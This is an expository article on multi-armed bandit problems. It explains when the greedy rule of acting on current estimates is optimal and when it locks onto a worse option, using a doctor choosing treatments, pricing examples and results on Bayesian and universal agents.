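# Learning without exploration: when acting greedily on current estimates is safe and what it costs when it is not

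## The decision problem, the greedy rule and how its cost is measured

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice among several options in which the decision-maker sees only the result of the option taken. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay out at different rates. Medical trials motivated the original work, which goes back to 1933, and the same model is now used for pricing, advertising, web search and routing network traffic. The problem is hard because each choice both earns something now and produces data for later choices. The greedy rule is the simplest response. It ignores the information a choice might provide and always takes the option that looks best on the data so far. In some problems it learns as well as methods that experiment on purpose, although most research on bandits treats it as a mistake.

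### The doctor's problem

A doctor has two treatments for an illness. Treatment A cures 50 percent of patients and treatment B cures 30 percent, but the doctor does not know these rates. The doctor gives each patient one treatment and sees whether the patient recovers before treating the next. Each treatment is an *arm*, or action. The outcome is the *reward*, here 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise, and the doctor's current figure for a treatment's cure rate is an *estimate*.

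*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a similar medical example and sets out the assumptions of the basic model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, each arm's rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and the learner observes only the chosen arm's reward. The last assumption fits a doctor, who sees only how the chosen treatment worked, but not an investor, who can look up how the stocks they didn't buy performed.

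Often the doctor already knows something about the patient, such as age or a test result. This information is called the *context*, and a problem that has one is a *contextual bandit*. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) writes the context of patient $t$ as a list of numbers $X_t$ and gives each treatment $i$ its own unknown list of weights $\beta_i$. The reward from giving treatment $i$ to patient $t$ is $X_t^\top \beta_i$ plus noise, and the doctor has to learn the weights of every treatment.

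*Regret* is the expected reward lost compared with always taking the truly best arm. Let $\mu(a)$ be the true mean reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ the largest of these means, and $a_t$ the arm chosen in round $t$. Regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = \mu^* \, T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Most theorems concern the average of this quantity over the random outcomes. Each patient who gets B adds 0.2 to the doctor's regret. A patient who gets A and fails to recover adds nothing, because the formula uses true cure rates rather than individual outcomes.

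With contexts the standard is stricter, because the doctor is compared with an oracle that picks the best treatment for each patient. Suppose half the patients at another clinic are young, A cures 70 percent of the young and 30 percent of the old, and B cures half of each group. Giving everybody the same treatment cures 50 percent, whichever treatment it is. The oracle gives A to the young and B to the old and cures 60 percent, so a doctor who settles on one treatment for all loses 0.1 recoveries per patient for as long as the practice runs.

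### Two versions of the greedy rule

At each step the greedy rule takes the action with the highest estimated reward given the data so far. In the simplest case the estimate is the sample average, which for A is recoveries on A divided by patients given A. With contexts, regression replaces the average. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) defines the rule for a learner with a set of candidate functions $f(x,a)$ that predict the reward of action $a$ in context $x$. The learner finds the candidate with the smallest sum of squared errors on past data, $\sum_s (f(x_s,a_s)-r_s)^2$, then takes the action for which that function predicts the highest reward in the current context.

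The Bayesian version starts from a prior belief about each arm and uses the posterior mean, which is the arm's average value under the learner's belief after seeing the data. For outcomes that are either successes or failures, such as whether a patient recovers, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, keep two counts per arm. They add one to the first after a success and one to the second after a failure, and estimate the success rate as the first count divided by the sum of both. If both counts start at 1, every success rate is equally plausible at the outset.

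The two versions can disagree when data are few. Suppose A has cured its only patient and B has cured seven of nine. The sample averages are 1.00 for A and 0.78 for B, so the first estimate favours A, but the posterior means are 2/3 (0.67) and 8/11 (0.73), which favour B. Such disagreements become less common as the number of patients grows. Writers on pricing and control call the greedy rule *myopic*, or *certainty-equivalent* because the learner acts as if the estimate were certain.

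Once an estimate is made, neither version takes account of how much evidence supports it. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms. The first has 600 successes in 1,000 trials, the second 400 in 1,000, and the third 2 in 5. A greedy learner chooses the first arm and will probably keep choosing it forever, although the third arm has about an 18 percent chance of being the best of the three.

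### What the growth of regret means

Regret nearly always rises with time, so what matters is how fast it rises. *Linear* regret grows in proportion to $T$, so the average loss per round does not approach zero. When regret grows more slowly than that, it is *sublinear*, and the average loss goes to zero. The table gives the common cases with all constants set to one, except in the linear row, which uses the doctor's loss of 0.2 per patient from always choosing B.

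| Growth of regret | After 10,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds | Average loss per round at 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, $0.2\,T$ | 2,000 | 200,000 | 0.2 |
| Two-thirds power, $T^{2/3}$ | 464 | 10,000 | 0.046 |
| Square root, $\sqrt{T}$ | 100 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Logarithmic, $\ln T$ | 9.2 | 13.8 | 0.0009 |

If two arms differ by a gap $\Delta$, a good algorithm needs on the order of $\ln T/\Delta^2$ trials of the worse arm before it can drop it with confidence. Each trial adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the total is on the order of $\ln T/\Delta$, which is logarithmic in $T$. For the doctor, with a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 patients, this means roughly 230 patients on B and 46 lost recoveries, again up to a constant.

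The square root appears in the bound because the gap may be tiny. Slivkins proves that for any algorithm with $K$ arms there is some problem on which regret reaches the order of $\sqrt{KT}$. The hard problems have a gap of order $\sqrt{K/T}$, which is about 1.4 percentage points for two treatments and 10,000 patients. Detecting a difference that small takes thousands of patients per treatment, and by then the series is nearly over. The square-root bound therefore describes the worst problem for a given length of time, while the logarithmic bound describes a fixed problem followed for a long time.

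Slivkins and colleagues say a greedy learner succeeds if its regret is sublinear and fails if it is linear. Expected regret can be linear even if only some runs go wrong. If one doctor in ten settled permanently on B and the other nine lost nothing, the average loss would be 0.02 recoveries per patient, or 200 over 10,000 patients.

### How deliberate explorers work

*Epsilon-greedy* learners act greedily in most rounds and, with a small probability ε, pick an arm at random. With a fixed ε of 0.1, the doctor gives a tenth of the patients a random treatment, half of those get B, and the loss stays at 0.01 per patient however many are treated. Slivkins shows that regret grows only as about $T^{2/3}$ if ε shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/3}$. The method is inefficient because it explores arms that are almost certainly bad as often as arms that are merely uncertain.

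*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) methods add a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and choose the arm with the highest total. In the version Slivkins presents, the bonus is $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$ for an arm tried $n$ times. Suppose $T$ is 10,000, A has cured 500 of 1,000 patients and B has cured 30 of 100. The totals are 0.50 + 0.14 for A and 0.30 + 0.43 for B, so the next patient gets B. If B's average stays at 0.30, the method returns to A once about 163 patients in total have received B. This method achieves the logarithmic rate on a fixed problem and comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate on the worst-case problem.

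*Thompson sampling* draws a success rate for each arm from the learner's posterior belief and takes the arm with the highest draw. The learner therefore chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the data. In the three-armed case above, Russo and colleagues put these probabilities at 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second arm gets almost no further trials, whereas epsilon-greedy would try it at random as often as the third.

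### The boundary of "exploration-free"

Exploration, in the strict sense, means choosing an action that does not currently look best in order to gain information for later choices. A greedy learner never does this, but details of the set-up can still give it data about the other actions.

The first such detail is the warm-up data. A sample average needs at least one observation, so somebody must have given each treatment at least once before the rule can start. If the doctor did so on purpose, the warm-up looks much like an exploration phase. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, address this objection to their own "warm start". They reply mainly that the number of initial observations they need does not depend on $T$, whereas a standard exploration phase has to grow as a power of $T$ if average regret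 is to vanish. That is a real difference, but patients in the warm-up may still receive a worse treatment.

The data may also include another learner's exploration. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) studies two algorithms that pool their observations, and proves that a greedy one can then have regret that stays constant as $T$ grows, while the other incurs the regret from exploring. Because results can depend so heavily on the warm-up data, Slivkins and colleagues define success as sublinear regret for any warm-up data, and failure as linear regret for some amount of it.

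Optimistic starting values are harder to classify. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study a rule that tries each arm once and then takes the arm with the highest value of

$$\frac{S + \alpha}{N + \beta},$$

where $S$ is the arm's successes, $N$ its trials, and α and β are imaginary successes and trials that the designer adds. Setting α to 1 and β to 2 gives the posterior mean from a uniform prior. Setting both to 10 credits every treatment with ten cures in ten patients. On average results, A's score then sinks to 0.6 after 40 real patients and B's after 13, so both treatments get a fair trial although the doctor never once picks the lower score. The rule is greedy at every step, and yet the designer chose the numbers so that arms would get tried. A good result for such a rule is partly a result about exploration.

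The way ties are broken also affects how many patients recover. If both treatments fail on their first patient, both averages are zero. *Garbage In, Reward Out* (2018) analyses a closely related learner that settles all ties by a single coin toss made before the first round. With probability one half the coin favours the worse arm, and if the better arm's first reward is 0, the learner never tries that arm again. For the doctor's two treatments, this alone loses at least 500 recoveries over 10,000 patients. Tossing a fresh coin at each tie gives the better treatment more chances, because the doctor keeps switching at random until one of the two produces a cure, but the doctor can still settle on the worse treatment.

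Randomness can also enter through the estimates. *RIE-Greedy* (Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues, 2026) always takes the action with the highest prediction, but when the prediction model stops training depends on a random split of the data. The chosen action therefore varies roughly as it would under Thompson sampling, even though the method has no separate exploration step.

### Why people avoid exploring

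The most obvious reason not to explore is that, in medicine, it means giving a patient a treatment the doctor currently believes is inferior in order to help later patients. Kannan and colleagues find the same conflict in lending and in parole, where exploring could mean releasing a prisoner who, based on the data, is likely to commit a violent crime. Bird, Barocas and colleagues raise the concern in *Exploring or Exploiting?* about automated systems that experiment on the public in areas such as transport and health. Exploration can also cause lasting commercial losses. Bastani and colleagues mention the customer who sees an unsuitable advertisement and never comes back.

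Exploration is also often hard to engineer. UCB and Thompson sampling both need a formula for the uncertainty in predicted rewards, but firms often make these predictions with large ensembles of decision trees or with neural networks, which have no ready formula for it. Li and colleagues describe an alternative, FALCON, that works with any prediction model but requires a bound on the model's error. If the engineer sets the bound badly, the method can end up acting only greedily or only at random. A greedy system needs only the prediction model, which the firm wants to improve anyway.

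Sometimes nobody can order an experiment. An online shop, for example, cannot make its customers buy and review an unknown product, and customers tend to choose what is familiar or well reviewed. Slivkins and colleagues note that a platform can use incentives to get users to explore, though this adds some cost and complexity.

Patients can also lose out when a trial doesn't explore. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) compares the losses with and without exploration in simulated trials of 148 patients, with cure rates of 0.3 and 0.5, the same as in the doctor's example. Giving everyone the better treatment would cure 74 patients on average. Equal randomization cured 59.2, a version of Thompson sampling 64.9, UCB 66.0 and the greedy rule 67.8. The greedy rule had the lowest regret of these four, at about 6 recoveries. The Gittins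 index, which adds to each treatment's estimate a calculated value for what using that treatment again would teach, cured more, at 70.2. Growth rates of regret describe the long run and don't determine which rule is best after 148 patients.

The number of cures also had about twice the spread in the greedy trials as in the randomized ones. The final statistical test detected the difference between the treatments in 81 percent of the randomized trials but only 23 percent of the greedy ones, so a greedy trial is less useful for choosing treatments for later patients.

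A doctor who will not experiment therefore still needs results from the treatment that looks worse. Sometimes the doctor gets them without trying, through *incidental exploration*, for instance because patients differ and the treatment that looks best changes from one patient to the next. Whether the greedy rule is safe depends on where this information can come from without deliberate experiments, and on whether there is enough of it.

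## When the greedy choice is the optimal choice

How much information a doctor needs depends on the doctor's goal, so a rule can be safe by one standard and fail by another. One goal is to learn how well each treatment works. Sublinear regret is a weaker goal, since it only requires the average loss per patient to shrink to zero. Economists and Bayesian statisticians often aim to maximize expected total reward given the decision-maker's initial beliefs, with later rewards counting for less.

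### Three meanings of "safe"

Suppose a doctor knows from long use that an established treatment cures 50 percent of patients. A new treatment cures either everybody or nobody, so a single trial would show which. Let $q$ be the doctor's probability that it cures everybody. Each patient counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is the *discount factor*. With γ at 0.9, the tenth patient counts for 0.39 times as much as the first. The same weights arise if all patients matter equally but each has a 10 percent chance of being the last.

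These weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10, so using the established treatment throughout is worth 5 cures. Trying the new treatment once, and keeping it only if it works, is worth

$$\frac{q}{1-\gamma} + (1-q)\,\frac{0.5\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The table compares these policies, along with tossing a coin for every patient, by all three standards. The losses and cures are averages over the doctor's uncertainty.

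| Chance that the new treatment works | Policy | Learns whether it works | Long-run loss per patient | Discounted cures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | Never try it | No | 0.2 | 5.00 |
| 40% | Try it once | Yes | 0 | 6.70 |
| 40% | Toss a coin every time | Yes | 0.25 | 4.50 |
| 5% | Never try it | No | 0.025 | 5.00 |
| 5% | Try it once | Yes | 0 | 4.78 |

The doctor who assigns treatments by coin toss learns which one is better but never uses that knowledge. When the new treatment has a 5 percent chance of being better, the policy with the most discounted cures never tries it, although that policy's expected regret is linear. The greedy rule never tries it either, because the established treatment has the higher estimate, so the greedy rule is optimal in this case. It makes the same choice for the same reason when the chance is 40 percent, but that is a mistake even by the doctor's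 own beliefs.

### What information is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free evidence never lowers expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) presents the proof and its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a theorem in Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

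Good considers a decision-maker with several hypotheses $H_i$, several possible acts, and an experiment with possible outcomes $E_k$. Let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $j$ if hypothesis $i$ is true, and define

$$f(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

This is what act $j$ contributes to expected utility through the cases in which outcome $k$ occurs. Somebody who sees the outcome first can choose the best act for each outcome, while somebody who doesn't look must choose one act for all of them. The proof rests on the inequality

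$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

A person who learns the outcome before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one who doesn't, because they can always ignore it and make the choice they would have made without it. The two do equally well if one act is best whatever the outcome, so evidence that couldn't change the choice is worth nothing.

Suppose a free laboratory test could reveal whether the new treatment works. With $q$ at 0.4, the test would raise the expected cure rate from 0.5 to $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, a gain of 0.2 cures per patient.

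A bandit problem has no such test, so the doctor has to give the new treatment to a patient. Its expected success rate is 0.4, which means giving up 0.1 cures on that patient. Each later patient then gains 0.2 cures on average, and the later patients' weights add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The trial is worthwhile if $0.2\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds 0.1, that is, when γ is above one third.

Good's theorem applies to results from the treatment the doctor would have given anyway, because getting them requires no sacrifice of expected benefit. A greedy learner uses these results, but it never gives up expected immediate benefit to get more evidence. The greedy rule is therefore optimal only where no evidence is worth that sacrifice.

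### The Gittins index

An arm's Gittins index is the known, constant success rate that would leave the doctor indifferent between that rate and the arm. For the new treatment, setting the two values equal gives

$$\lambda = \frac{q}{1-(1-q)\,\gamma}.$$

When $q$ is 0.4, the index is 0.40 if γ is 0, 0.57 if γ is 0.5 and 0.87 if γ is 0.9. The established treatment has an index of 0.5 at every γ, because the doctor learns nothing from using it again. When arms are independent and discounting is geometric, as here, choosing the arm with the highest index in every round maximizes expected discounted reward.

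The greedy rule ranks arms by their current estimates, so in these problems it is optimal if the indices rank them the same way. At γ = 0.9, the two rankings differ when $q$ is between 1/11 and 1/2. Both put the new treatment first when $q$ is above 1/2 and the established treatment first when $q$ is below 1/11.

### Cases in which greed is exactly optimal

Without the established treatment, the doctor might instead choose between two new ones, each of which cures everybody or nobody. Their chances of working are 0.4 and 0.6. At γ = 0.9 their indices are 0.87 and 0.94, so the treatment with the better estimate also has the higher index. Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *A Class of Bandit Problems Yielding Myopic Optimal Strategies*, prove this for any number of independent arms that each follow one of the same two reward distributions. Both the index and the expected reward rise strictly with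 the probability that the arm is of the better type, so the greedy choice is the only optimal one for any discount factor and any two reward distributions.

In this class the greedy rule also avoids getting stuck on a worse treatment. If the doctor keeps using a treatment of the worse type, the probability that it is of the better type falls towards zero, and another treatment eventually overtakes it. The doctor ends up with a treatment of the better type if there is one, perhaps without ever learning what the others were. The result depends on every treatment having the same two possible types. It no longer holds if one treatment has a known success rate of 0.5, because using that treatment provides no information and using the others does.

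In 1962, Feldman proved that the greedy rule is also exactly optimal when the doctor knows that one treatment cures 50 percent of patients and the other 30 percent, but not which is which. The Gittins index doesn't apply here because the arms are not independent. A cure with treatment A makes it more likely that A is the better treatment and, equally, that B is the worse one. According to *A Confirmation of a Conjecture on the Feldman's Two-armed Bandit Problem* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2022), Bradt and colleagues had proved that the greedy rule is optimal when the two success rates add up to one. They conjectured that it is optimal for other pairs too, and checked this for up to eight trials. Feldman's proof covers any number of trials.

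The reason is easiest to see when the rates add up to 100 percent. If they are 70 and 30 percent, and the doctor is 60 percent sure that A is the better treatment, a cure with A has probability 0.54 and raises that belief to 78 percent. A failure with B has the same probability and the same effect on the belief. A failure with A and a cure with B match in the same way. The doctor therefore learns the same amount from either treatment, so only the immediate chance of a cure matters.

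With cure rates of 50 and 30 percent, the doctor learns different things from the two treatments. If the doctor is 60 percent sure that A is the better one, no single result from A would change the next choice, but a cure with B would. With two patients left, starting with B raises the second patient's chance of a cure from 0.420 to 0.424 but lowers the first patient's from 0.420 to 0.380, a loss ten times the gain. By Feldman's theorem, the gain from such information never exceeds the loss, however many patients remain. The greedy doctor also eventually learns which treatment is better, because results from either one are evidence about both.

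Rodman's *On the Many-armed Bandit Problem* (1978) extended Feldman's result to more than two arms. Chen and colleagues extended it to decision-makers who don't simply add up rewards. They show that the greedy rule is optimal exactly when, at every level of wealth, one draw from the distribution labelled better has at least as high an expected utility as one draw from the other. If outcomes are only successes and failures, any utility that increases with successes meets this condition, so the greedy rule also maximizes the chance of reaching any given number of successes. With other rewards the condition can fail, for example if the decision-maker dislikes risk and the arm with the higher average is much riskier.

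The greedy rule is optimal for Feldman's doctor because the two hypotheses swap the same two success rates between the treatments. Cha and Lee (2002), in *A Note on the Two Dependent Bernoulli Arms*, call it well known that the rule is optimal whenever there are just two hypotheses, but this is too broad. The choice between the established treatment and the all-or-nothing one also has only two hypotheses, and there the greedy rule can lose 1.7 discounted cures. Kelley (1974), in *A Note on the Bernoulli Two-Armed Bandit Problem*, gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for the greedy rule to be optimal with two arbitrary pairs of success rates.

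### A very patient doctor whose patients differ

Acting greedily should do worst when the doctor is very patient, because information then stays useful for longer. In the choice between the established and the new treatment, the smallest $q$ that justifies a trial falls from 1/11 at γ = 0.9 to about 1/100 at γ = 0.99, and approaches zero as γ approaches one. Woodroofe showed in 1979 that this changes when the doctor sees a context (a *covariate*, in statistics) for each patient.

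The setting is a *one-armed bandit*, in which one treatment is known and the other is not. As Bastani and colleagues describe the result, the greedy policy achieves the optimal discounted reward as the discount factor approaches one. Sarkar (1991) reached the same conclusion in a more general model in *One-Armed Bandit Problems with Covariates*.

A covariate can help a greedy doctor keep learning. Let the new treatment's advantage over the old one be $x - \theta$, where $x$ is a test result the doctor sees and θ is an unknown constant. If test results range widely enough, some patients will have an $x$ above the doctor's current estimate of θ, whatever that estimate is. The greedy doctor gives those patients the new treatment because it looks better for them, and each outcome improves the estimate. An optimal doctor might use the new treatment a little more at first, but the benefit of doing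 so becomes negligible over a long enough future.

Woodroofe and Sarkar both assume a single covariate and a doctor whose prior is correct, meaning that they average performance over that same prior. A regret bound must hold for each fixed value of the unknown constant, and their result about the average does not guarantee this.

### Optimal learners who settle on the wrong action

Even an optimal learner can get stuck on the wrong action, as a greedy one can. The classic example is in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974). A seller chooses among a finite set of prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. The seller maximizes expected discounted profit over an infinite future, experimenting whenever that is worthwhile. Rothschild proves that, with positive probability, this seller stops experimenting and charges the wrong price from then on.

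A shop that can charge either of two prices shows why. The owner knows that 60 percent of customers will buy at a price of 5, which earns 3 per customer on average. At a price of 10, the owner thinks it equally likely that 40 percent or 20 percent will buy, which would earn an average of 4 or 2. Each customer who doesn't buy at 10 multiplies the odds that the rate is 40 percent rather than 20 percent by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

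Good's theorem limits how long the owner should keep trying the higher price. Even if one more customer at that price would reveal the truth completely, another trial is worthwhile only if the odds in favour of 40 percent are at least $1-\gamma$. With γ at 0.9, that threshold is 0.1. Nine lost sales in a row bring the odds down to 0.075, so by then an optimal owner has certainly gone back to the lower price. Sales at the lower price give no information about demand at the higher one, so the owner never returns to the higher price.

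If the true rate is 40 percent, nine lost sales in a row have a probability of about 1 percent. The chance of permanent error is at least that large, and probably larger, because the bound is generous and the owner should give up sooner. More patience reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. With γ at 0.99, the same bound allows 17 lost sales in a row, which have a probability of about 1 in 6,000. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) studies this outcome for bandits more generally. *Endogenous data* are data generated by the learner's own choices, and *incomplete learning* means that, with positive probability, the learner settles on a false belief that it never tests.

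*Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) considers a decision-maker who discounts the future and may give up reward now for information. Under general conditions, the decision-maker's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in only some problems.

These problems differ in whether the learner can settle on an uninformative action, meaning one whose results are equally likely under every remaining hypothesis. The shop owner can do so by charging the lower price, but Feldman's doctor can't, because each treatment's success rate differs between the two hypotheses. With a continuous range of prices, the uninformative action may be a single price at which rival demand curves cross.

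### Agents that consider every computable world

One might hope that a learner with a broad enough set of hypotheses would escape this. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It gives some prior probability to every computable environment, updates by Bayes' rule and chooses actions to maximize expected discounted reward. AIXI is far from greedy, since it plans ahead and counts the value of information. Even so, Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that it can remain suboptimal forever. ("Greedy" in that title covers agents that maximize long-run expected reward.)

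Leike (2016) gives a version of the proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. In one environment, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, while exploring leads through a stretch of zero rewards that covers nearly all the future the agent cares about. Suppose a Bayesian agent explored there infinitely often. It learns to predict the results of its own policy, so at those moments it would come to expect almost no reward. But this environment keeps at least its prior weight $w$, because the data always fit it, and the agent could get 1/2 there by playing safe. Under the best policy, the agent must therefore always expect a reward of at least $w/2$. This is a contradiction, so the agent explores only finitely often.

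So the agent explores only finitely often. A second environment could be identical until exploration has stopped, but give a reward of 1 for exploring afterwards. The agent would never discover this and would lose 1/2 at every step from then on. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

In this proof the agent fails because the world changes after it stops exploring. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad prior can prevent exploration from the first step. For any computable policy, they build a "dogmatic prior" that puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy and gives zero reward forever after any deviation. While the agent follows the policy, this world and the normal one produce the same observations, so no amount of data changes the agent's relative belief in them.

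Suppose the agent gives the punishing world a probability of 10/11 and the normal one 1/11. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a deviation is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If the prescribed policy is worth more than 0.1, the agent's only optimal choice is to follow it. In a bandit problem, this kind of prior can keep the agent on any arm with a nonzero expected reward. Leike and Hutter also describe an agent that predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, worse than guessing, because its prior makes it stick to a poor policy.

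The result has limits. Leike and Hutter identify Markov decision processes where the Bayes-optimal agent does learn to act optimally, provided that it can always return to every state and its planning horizon grows without bound. They also note that an agent that plans only one step ahead succeeds at sequence prediction, so planning further ahead doesn't always protect against a bad prior.

### Is it irrational to stop exploring?

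Neither the shop owner nor the dogmatic agent makes a mistake in reasoning by the standard of expected discounted reward, because both do the best they can given their beliefs and the weight they put on the future. Anyone who objects has to dispute those beliefs, that weight, or the standard itself.

The doctor who gives the new treatment a 5 percent chance is right to refuse the trial, given that belief and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A critic could reasonably argue that 5 percent is too low, or that γ = 0.9 gives too little weight to later patients, since the trial would be worth making at γ = 0.99. Those arguments dispute the doctor's belief and discount factor, but they don't show that the choice was wrong given both. The doctor who refuses the trial at 40 percent did choose badly, although an observer would see the same behaviour and the same linear regret.

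One way to reject the standard is to require every learner to find the best action eventually, but this requirement has drawbacks. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that adding Thompson sampling can reduce the problem for AIXI, and Leike proves that Thompson sampling comes to act optimally, in expectation, in every environment of the class it considers. Leike and Hutter are less sure that eventual optimality is the right aim. An agent can achieve it by walking into a trap, where the best available policy is easy to find because every option is equally bad. BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with an added exploration rule, meets a weak version of the requirement, but only by taking actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

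The dogmatic prior is harder to defend than the doctor's 5 percent, because it assigns a high probability to an arbitrary punishment for which there is no evidence. The agent's own experience will never count against that belief, so any correction has to come from somebody else's data or an argument about which priors are reasonable.

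## How a greedy learner gets stuck on a worse option

A greedy learner with an ordinary prior can settle permanently on the worse of two ordinary treatments after some early bad luck.

### The two-arm trap

Suppose treatment A cures 60 percent of patients and treatment B cures 40 percent. A doctor tries each treatment on one patient, then always uses the one with the higher observed cure rate. A fails on its first patient with probability 0.4 and B cures its first patient with probability 0.4, so both happen with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In that case, A's observed cure rate is 0 and B's is 1. Later failures lower B's rate, but its first cure keeps the rate above 0, so the doctor never uses A again.

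Each patient who gets B instead of A lowers the expected number of cures by 0.2, which adds up to 2,000 over 10,000 patients. This path has probability 0.16, so it alone adds about 320 to expected regret. The table shows all four possible starts for a doctor who tosses a coin each time the averages are equal.

| First patient on A | First patient on B | Probability | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
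| Cured | Not cured | 0.36 | The doctor uses A from then on |
| Not cured | Cured | 0.16 | The doctor uses B from then on |
| Not cured | Not cured | 0.24 | The next cure decides: A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.4 |
| Cured | Cured | 0.24 | Either treatment can win, but A usually does |

The third row adds 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096 to the risk. The doctor therefore gets stuck on B at least 25.6 percent of the time, which means about 512 fewer cures on average.

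Treating more patients doesn't help. After 10,000 patients, the doctor's estimate for B is close to the true rate of 0.40, but the estimate of 0 for A still rests on one person. Further results from B only confirm that B cures about 40 percent of patients. The false belief that A cures nobody is a simple case of a decoy, a false model that correctly predicts the results of the chosen action.

Each treatment's results can be thought of as a list fixed in advance, with the doctor reading the next entry whenever a patient gets that treatment. The doctor drops a treatment for good once its running average falls below the lowest value the other's will ever reach. Ties aside, the doctor therefore settles on the treatment whose running average has the higher minimum. A has the higher average in the long run, but one bad stretch near the start can give it the lower minimum.

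### How much warm-up data it takes

Now suppose the doctor starts with ten patients on each treatment. The chance that A fails on all ten is only about 1 in 10,000, but the doctor can get stuck on B even when A does better than that. After ten patients each, B has the higher average about 13 percent of the time. When B leads, the doctor will still return to A if it cured at least four of its ten, because B's average eventually falls to 0.4. If A cured three or fewer, B's average may stay above A's forever. The doctor never returns to A in about 3 percent of all cases, which means around 60 fewer expected cures over 10,000 patients.

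Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove how this risk depends on the amount of warm-up data. They describe customers who read all earlier reviews and then buy one of two products, but a single greedy learner faces the same mathematics. With $N_0$ warm-up observations of each arm and a gap of $\Delta$ between the arms, the probability that the learner never tries the better arm again is at least

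$$\frac{c_1}{\sqrt{N_0}}\; e^{-c_2 N_0 \Delta^2},$$

where the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on how far the success rates are from 0 and 1.

The proof multiplies the probabilities of two independent events. In the first, the better arm's warm-up average is slightly below the worse arm's true rate. If the gap is small compared with $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, sampling error makes this fairly likely however large $N_0$ is. In the second, the worse arm's running average never drops more than about $1/\sqrt{N_0}$ below its true rate, which has probability on the order of $1/\sqrt{N_0}$.

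When the arms are close, quadrupling the warm-up data only halves the bound. The exponential factor starts to matter at around $1/\Delta^2$ observations per arm, which is 25 patients for a gap of 0.2 but 2,500 for a gap of 0.02. A doctor who doesn't know the gap can't tell how many patients are enough. To find the better arm reliably, the warm-up has to give each arm about as many trials as a deliberate explorer would give the worse arm.

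These results are lower bounds with unspecified constants, so they don't show how large the risk is in a particular problem. Banihashem and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations for each of two pairs of arms, one at 0.55 and 0.45 and the other at 0.51 and 0.49. They found substantial failure rates over 1,000 rounds for both pairs.

A modest allowance for uncertainty reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If the learner adds a bonus of $\sqrt{\eta/n}$ to the average of an arm with $n$ observations, and η is fixed, the probability of failure is still at least of the order of $e^{-c\eta}$ for some constant $c$, and regret is still linear. To avoid this, the bonus has to grow with the length of the series, as it does in UCB. Optimistic starting values are also a fixed allowance, so they don't remove the risk either. Subtracting an allowance for uncertainty does no better than the plain greedy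 rule.

Adding arms can make a greedy learner more likely to get stuck. If one arm is best and many others are nearly as good, the learner can get stuck on any of the others, and the guaranteed minimum probability of failure rises with their number until it reaches one half. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* treats the general problem, and *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) concludes from it that failure with positive probability is typical of bandits with finitely many arms.

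### A greedy learner with a correct prior

A Bayesian doctor avoids the simplest form of the trap, because a single failure doesn't bring a posterior mean down to zero. With a uniform prior, the estimates after the bad start are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. B's estimate then falls towards 0.4. A gets another chance if B's estimate drops to 1/3 along the way, but there is a 0.44 probability that it never drops that far.

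Banihashem and colleagues show that this can happen even when the prior is correct. Suppose the true success rates are drawn from the doctor's prior, which gives A an average of 0.6 and B an average of 0.5. Then the probability that a greedy doctor never tries B is at least 0.1, the difference between the two averages, however long the series lasts.

To prove this, let $Z$ be A's expected advantage over B given the data so far, which starts at 0.1. A Bayesian can't expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction, so the average of $Z$ over all possible histories stays at 0.1. This remains true if we stop each history when the doctor first tries B, or at the end of the series if that never happens. In the histories where the doctor tries B, $Z$ is at most 0 at that moment, since otherwise a greedy doctor would have stayed with A. In the others, $Z$ is at most 1. For the average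 to be 0.1, the doctor must never try B in at least a tenth of the histories. The argument also holds if the doctor believes that results from A carry some information about B.

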